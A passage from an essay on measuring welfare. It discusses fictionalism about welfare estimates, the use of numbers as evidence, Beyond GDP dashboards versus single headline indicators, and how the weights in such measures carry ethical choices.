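His example also works because hardly anyone thinks alcoholism would be good for her. She would be miserable, fail to get what she wants, and lose friends and her health, so by the main theories of welfare she is better off with the crude rule. Those theories give different answers about policies P and Q. The case for deciding by a crude metric is therefore weakest where people disagree about the goal.

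Metrics can also improve on the values people start with. In Science Friday's *We're All Being Played By Metrics* (2026), the host pointed out to Nguyen that employers use them in hiring to counter their own bias. Nguyen replied that metrics are both powerful and limited because they record only what everyone can count in the same way. An employer who suspects that he favours people like himself has reason to accept that limit, because he already knows that fairness is the aim and that his own judgement is a poor guide to it. A ministry choosing between P and Q does not know that life satisfaction is the aim, or that its own judgement is a poor guide to it.

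Consent is also harder to obtain for a whole country. The woman at risk of alcoholism chooses a rule for herself, but a government that maximises life satisfaction chooses one for citizens who hold other views of welfare. The government could ask them first, but Nguyen argues that large groups tend to settle on what they can easily count, even when everyone takes part. He once set shared goals with humanities staff at his university, and they agreed to seek 5% more posts and a 20% rise in the representation of people of colour. He also wanted to promote creative work, but nobody could find a way to track it over the years.

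Nguyen proposes keeping values at several scales, as a federal country does with laws. Everyone can share one precise target for cutting carbon emissions or vaccinating children, because acting together matters so much for these goals, while people choose their own standards for fitness, music and family life. Welfare is hard to place in this scheme because a treasury needs some common standard to divide a national budget, but that standard has to cover the parts of life in which Nguyen thinks people should be free to differ.

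## Using a welfare number while knowing that it is made

A treasury that has to divide one budget needs some way to compare a hospital with a school, even if nobody can say what welfare is. Richard Bruns addresses this problem in *Welfare Estimation*, a series of essays on cost-benefit analysis that includes "Welfare is a Myth". He holds that welfare is a fiction, so nobody can discover how much of it a policy produces, and he regards estimating it as engineering, in which people build a tool to serve a need. He would keep the fiction because he thinks it helps people act together better than any alternative he knows. Philosophers call this fictionalism, the view that people can usefully talk as if something existed without believing that it does, much as readers discuss where Sherlock Holmes lived.

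### Athena's virtue

Bruns explains his view with a parable in which ancient Athens has survived into the age of computers. Its citizens believe that the purpose of life is to show the virtues of the goddess Athena. They used to argue endlessly about which taxes were more virtuous, and the most persuasive speaker usually won. Now scholars ask people many narrow questions, such as whether Athena would be more pleased with someone who speaks kindly to a stranger or someone who moves a rock that might hurt the stranger's toe. They use the answers to calculate how much Athena-virtue each policy will create. Foreigners know that Athena does not exist and that the surveys are a complicated way of asking Athenians what they like. But they can see that the city runs better, because people who disagree now conduct another survey or look for mistakes in a rival's calculations.

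Bruns also compares welfare estimates with elections. Most voters know that an election only combines their preferences under rules set in advance, and does not reveal a truth about the universe. He wants cost-benefit analysis to be simple enough for a high-school class to contribute to it. He would not let it override values such as liberty, but would use it where no such value is involved or where several conflict.

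Athens depends on sincere belief, whereas an election works even though voters know that people made the rules. A sincere Athenian reifies Athena's virtue and has no reason to ask what the surveys leave out. If the citizens become convinced that Athena loves statues, the scholars will recommend statues over sewers, and if a doctor points to the cholera cases, they can reply that only Athena's approval counts. Elections are the safer model because voters can campaign to change rules they dislike without first giving up a religious belief.

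### Does physics make welfare unreal?

Bruns argues that the world consists of particles whose behaviour mathematics explains, and that human brains add all the labels. On this view, welfare is one of those labels and has no objective existence.

This argument would make too many things fictions. No single molecule has a temperature, yet heat flows from hot things to cold ones whatever anyone believes. A complete list of particles would not include hurricanes, money or toothache either. Bruns accepts much of this, since he says that all concepts are artificial and that shared myths are real in social life. But if every concept is a fiction in this sense, calling welfare a fiction gives us no reason to treat a welfare estimate differently from a weather forecast.

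Money depends on people's agreement, but a toothache would hurt even if everyone agreed that it did not exist. If hedonists are right, welfare consists of experiences like the toothache, which are real. But people still construct the total, because somebody has to decide how to weigh a toothache against a lonely evening, or one person's pain against another's.

Bruns could make a better case without physics by pointing out that rival measures of welfare have never come to agree the way thermometers did. This is a reason to doubt that a welfare total refers to a single quantity, though not that pain is real.

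### Better and worse estimates of a fiction

If no estimate is correct, it is unclear what could make one better than another. Part of the answer is that some estimates contain fewer mistakes. An election official can miscount the ballots even if there is no "will of the people" apart from the votes. Similarly, an analyst who surveys the wrong people, adds up the answers incorrectly or overestimates how many deaths a programme prevents has made a mistake on any view of welfare.

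It is harder to say what makes one set of rules better than another. If coordination were all that mattered, the Athenians could consult an oracle, since any answer everyone accepts will end an argument. Bruns needs a reason to prefer surveys, and his parable includes one: what Athenians consider virtuous corresponds fairly well to what most people agree is a good life. This standard does not depend on Athena or the scholars' calculations. Bruns can say that it rests on agreement and not on a fact about welfare, but he is then judging surveys by how well they reflect what people value. A hedonist will object that people sometimes value what does not make them happy.

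Bruns advises analysts to believe the myth "a little, but not too much". He thinks an election worker should likewise believe, with part of her mind, that the will of the people is real and that she must not tamper with it. But she doesn't need this belief, just as a football referee doesn't need to think that goals exist in nature to take them seriously. She can refuse to tamper because she agreed to follow the rules and the voters are relying on her.

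Half-believing a welfare number is also hard in practice. An analyst looking for an error has to assume that there is a right answer, but when someone complains about the weights, she has to remember that somebody chose them. She can do both if she separates the factual estimates from the chosen values. For example, she can be confident that a programme prevented about 200 deaths and still say openly that her office chose the value it places on preventing each one.

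### Two jars of water

The Happier Lives Institute takes nearly the opposite view. It imagines two people trying to judge which of two oddly shaped jars holds more water. They are guessing about a fact, and would stop guessing if they could measure it. The institute thinks that whether a cure or a cash payment adds more to wellbeing is also a factual question, provided that people agree on what wellbeing is. It counts two other questions as moral: which things are good in themselves and how to combine them into an overall value.

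This division helps people find out what they disagree about. GiveWell, the charity evaluator, has asked how many years of doubled consumption are worth as much as saving a young child's life. One person may give a high number because she thinks extra money does little for happiness, and another because he thinks saving a life matters more than making people happy. Better data might change her answer but not his. The institute complains that because GiveWell combines such answers, a critic cannot tell whether the disagreement is about facts or values.

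The analogy is limited because people who agree that wellbeing is happiness still have no instrument that reads the same for everyone, whereas people who agree on what "more water" means can compare the two jars with a measuring jug. But the institute is right that not everything here is convention. If wellbeing is happiness, freeing someone from constant pain makes her better off, whatever rules the analysts adopt.

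A government can avoid choosing between Bruns and the institute by stating its assumptions with the result. It can say that if welfare is happiness and people use the survey scale in the same way, the cure adds more welfare than the payment. A realist and a fictionalist can both accept that statement, though they will disagree about whether anyone could discover that welfare is happiness.

### Letting numbers inform a decision

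In *Good Judgment with Numbers*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2024) treats a number as evidence, which can be weak, and rejects the idea that people must either obey a calculation or ignore it. Someone who knows only that a restaurant has a single five-star review should not expect a five-star meal, and GiveWell similarly adjusts striking estimates that have little support. If a calculation implies that a nuclear war would be for the best, Chappell thinks we should conclude that it contains a mistake, even before we find it.

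This advice doesn't depend on fictionalism, because someone who thinks welfare is real also has to use judgement. Chappell points out that utilitarians believe there is a precise answer to which action does the most good, but that nobody can easily find it.

Numbers help most when the differences are very large. Chappell compares spending $50,000 to train a guide dog with spending $50 to restore the sight of someone with trachoma, an eye infection. The trachoma treatment costs a thousandth as much, so it would come out ahead on almost any reasonable scale. The comparison of bednets with therapy, by contrast, depended mostly on a judgement about the neutral point.

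An official who is allowed to adjust any figure using her own judgement can keep adjusting it until it supports the project she already wanted, which is why distrusted agencies adopted strict rules. She can reduce this risk by publishing the original figure along with her reasons for departing from it.

### Publishing the choices

One reader of Chappell's essay complained that people repeat GiveWell's figure of about $5,500 per life saved without saying how uncertain it is. Chappell replied that a donor needs only the best estimate and can look up the details. But Chappell agreed with another reader's compromise, that anyone giving an estimate with an unusually wide range should say so. If a mechanic estimates $1,000 for a repair, that reader argued, the customer should be prepared to pay $1,200 but may fairly be angry at a bill for $2,000.

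A stated range for a welfare figure can mislead if it combines analysts' uncertainty about how many deaths the nets prevent with their choice of neutral point, because readers will think the whole range reflects ignorance about a hidden quantity. It is clearer to give a separate result for each neutral point and say where the ranking changes. Similarly, the statisticians comparing regions A and B could report that A leads whenever income has more than about 41% of the weight. Readers can then see which judgement the ranking depends on, though somebody still has to choose which weights to test and what to do when the ranking changes.

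*Counting What Counts* (2026), a report by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP requested by the UN Secretary-General, proposes a minimum standard for publishing national indicators. Countries would state each indicator's definition, source, known limitations and any changes of method. This would help readers avoid mistaking a revision like Ghana's for sudden growth. But readers could still ignore the notes, and governments competed over the Human Development Index despite a long report on its limits.

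A government can also limit a measure to stated uses, so that officials do not apply it to decisions it has not been tested for. The expert group says that people came to expect answers from GDP that it "was never designed to give". But the group wants governments to use its indicators in budgets, and international lenders to consider them when assessing debt and allocating cheap loans. These uses would give governments new reasons to improve the figures by whatever means are easiest. Stating the intended uses works only if decision-makers respect them, and Kuznets's warnings about national income had little effect.

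### Involving the people concerned

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova and the wellbeing researcher Mark Fabian argue that researchers should not define wellbeing by themselves, because calling someone's wellbeing high or low evaluates their life as well as describing it. They worked with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, and people who had experienced financial hardship to develop an account of thriving. Such people can point out what a standard questionnaire misses, and a definition they helped to write is less likely to express only the researchers' values.

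Governments have tried something similar on a national scale. In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* (Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon, 2026), the former leaders of Iceland and Scotland describe 39 Icelandic indicators based on what people said they valued. They cite Iceland's extension of parental leave to 12 months as an example of this approach in practice, but do not show that the indicators caused the reform. They also have an interest in presenting their policies favorably.

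People who take part in designing a measure may still disagree about what makes a good life. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP warns that the results of consultation depend on how organisers frame the questions and whose views they hear. Designing measures locally also makes comparison harder, since a measure that suits people in debt in Britain may be a poor guide to the lives of parents in Iceland.

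The group wants governments to involve civil society organisations when they adapt its indicators, and it recommends town hall meetings after each year's results appear. People who attend those meetings can argue about what the figures mean, but others have already chosen what to count.

### Thirty-one indicators or one

The group's own proposal is a dashboard, a set of indicators published side by side without a total.

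| Part of the dashboard | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current wellbeing | 14 | household income, life satisfaction, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | income inequality, women's pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | produced capital, trust in other people |

In *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards* (2026), Burger, Courchesne and colleagues support dashboards but want one headline figure at the top, people's own evaluation of their lives. They argue that without a headline figure, a dashboard gives no clear account of progress when its indicators move in different directions, and people can select the ones that suit them.

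Britain's dashboard illustrates the problem. ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) reports that GDP per head and the share of energy from low-carbon sources had risen by September. Self-reported health had worsened, the share of young people neither working nor studying had risen, and trust in the government was unchanged at about one person in four. A minister and her opponent could both quote this bulletin accurately by choosing different measures.

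The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP concedes that a dashboard cannot show whether such a country is better off overall. It recommends developing a few headline figures, but its members could not agree on any. They considered household income adjusted for inequality, and a version that would also adjust for health, the environment and other parts of life. The World Economic Forum (2026) has proposed its own headline figure that would combine an improved GDP with an index of typical households' living standards.

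A dashboard has no total, so nobody can mistake its total for the amount of welfare in a country. But readers can still reify the separate indicators. The UN group represents social capital by the share of people who say that most people can be trusted. If that share falls from 40% to 36%, a journalist may report that a tenth of the country's social capital has disappeared, although the only evidence is a change in answers to one question.

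A dashboard's designers also make choices that act as weights. The Club of Rome's *Building global consensus beyond GDP* calls 20 components the "sweet spot", while the UN group chose 31, Iceland 39 and Britain 59. British statisticians update only seven headline measures each quarter, so the rest don't influence anyone who reads only the quarterly bulletin. Counting how many indicators rose and how many fell weights them equally. The UN dashboard has three health indicators (healthy life expectancy, low birthweight and years of life lost to early death) but only one for life satisfaction, so counting would give health three times the weight of life satisfaction, though nobody argued for that ratio.

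### What a minister's decisions imply

The economist Marc Fleurbaey, who advised the UN group, argues in *On dashboards and indicators* (2026) that anyone who makes consistent decisions from a dashboard is using a ranking that a single number could represent.

Suppose a minister accepts a policy that raises a health score by one point and lowers an income score by three, then rejects another that would raise health by one point and lower income by only one. If she had reversed both decisions, the country would have had the same health and two more points of income. To avoid such waste, she has to trade health for income at a consistent rate, even if she never writes it down. Unless she publishes the rate, the public cannot easily see it.

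Fleurbaey shows that a dashboard does not remove the need for weights, but a few decisions do not determine those weights exactly. If the minister accepts the one-point loss and rejects the three-point loss, we know only that she values a point of health at between one and three points of income. She may have no more precise view, and may not need one until she faces a loss between the two. Even an exact rate would, like Bob's utilities, only record preferences and would not show how much welfare the country contains.

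### Taking the weights from satisfaction

Burger and colleagues would estimate weights from survey data. In an invented example, if unemployed people rated their lives 0.8 points lower than otherwise similar people, and lonely people rated theirs 1.6 points lower, loneliness would have twice the weight of unemployment. Other researchers can check the calculation, which makes it harder to choose weights to suit a favoured policy.

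But the weights measure how strongly each condition is associated with satisfaction, so using them to judge progress already assumes that satisfaction is what matters. If people adapt to a disability, it will have a small weight, even if it prevents them from doing much that they otherwise could. Burger and colleagues mention the economist Amartya Sen's worry that very poor people may report satisfaction because they have adjusted to hardship. They reply that homeless people usually report lower wellbeing, and that it is paternalistic to insist that someone should be unhappy. Their reply is a fair warning against ignoring what people say about themselves, but it doesn't show that satisfaction captures everything that is good for them.

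How researchers interpret the decline in American women's reported happiness depends on that assumption, even when they don't dispute the survey results. Benjamin and colleagues took the decline as a reason to doubt happiness reports, whereas Burger and colleagues took it as a sign that the experts' indicators missed something important.

Burger and colleagues also admit that satisfaction can rise at the expense of future generations, or for some people and not others, so they want indicators of sustainability and inequality beside the headline figure. If satisfaction rises while the environment deteriorates, a minister again has to weigh one against the other, and cannot use present satisfaction to decide how much weight to give people not yet born.

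### Several headlines

In its slides on composite indices, the UN Statistics Division asks for "objective weights which fairly reflect relative values". Statisticians can be objective in one sense, by applying the same weights to every country, but whether those weights are fair is an ethical question. Fleurbaey concludes that a society whose members disagree about ethics should publish several headline figures, each based on a different view of justice and each with its own dashboard.

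They could differ in a simplified case where one person earns 100, another earns 20, and the government can either leave their incomes unchanged or transfer 20 from the first to the second.

| View | Headline figure | No transfer | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | income of the worse-off person | 20 | 40 |
| Libertarian | lowest ratio of income after tax and transfers to earnings | 1 | 0.8 |
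| Meritocratic | average income of the worse-off social background | 60 | 60 |
| Utilitarian | total satisfaction, if it is the square root of income | 14.5 | 15.3 |

The transfer is an improvement according to the egalitarian and utilitarian figures and a loss according to the libertarian figure. It makes no difference according to the meritocratic figure if both people had the same start in life. If they came from different backgrounds, the meritocratic figure would rise from 20 to 40 and the transfer would count as an improvement. A reader who sees all four figures can tell that the dispute is about justice and not the accuracy of the income data.

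Somebody still has to decide which views deserve a figure. Fleurbaey would include every "reasonable" school of thought and exclude those that are inconsistent or rest on principles such as racism. Politicians could also quote only the figure that favours them, but a rival could cite another official figure and ask them why they chose theirs.

Brosio and Giovannini (2026), in *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe*, report that GDP per head grew by 25% in the United States and 17% in the European Union between 2010 and 2023. Over the same period, a wellbeing index from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre rose by 1.2 points in the United States and 9.5 in the EU. The index is useful evidence that Europe did better on several things that GDP leaves out, but the claim that its wellbeing improved nearly eight times as much depends on how the index combines them. The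 same research found that the EU has fewer resources for future investment, so an index that gave more weight to the future could make the comparison less favourable to Europe.
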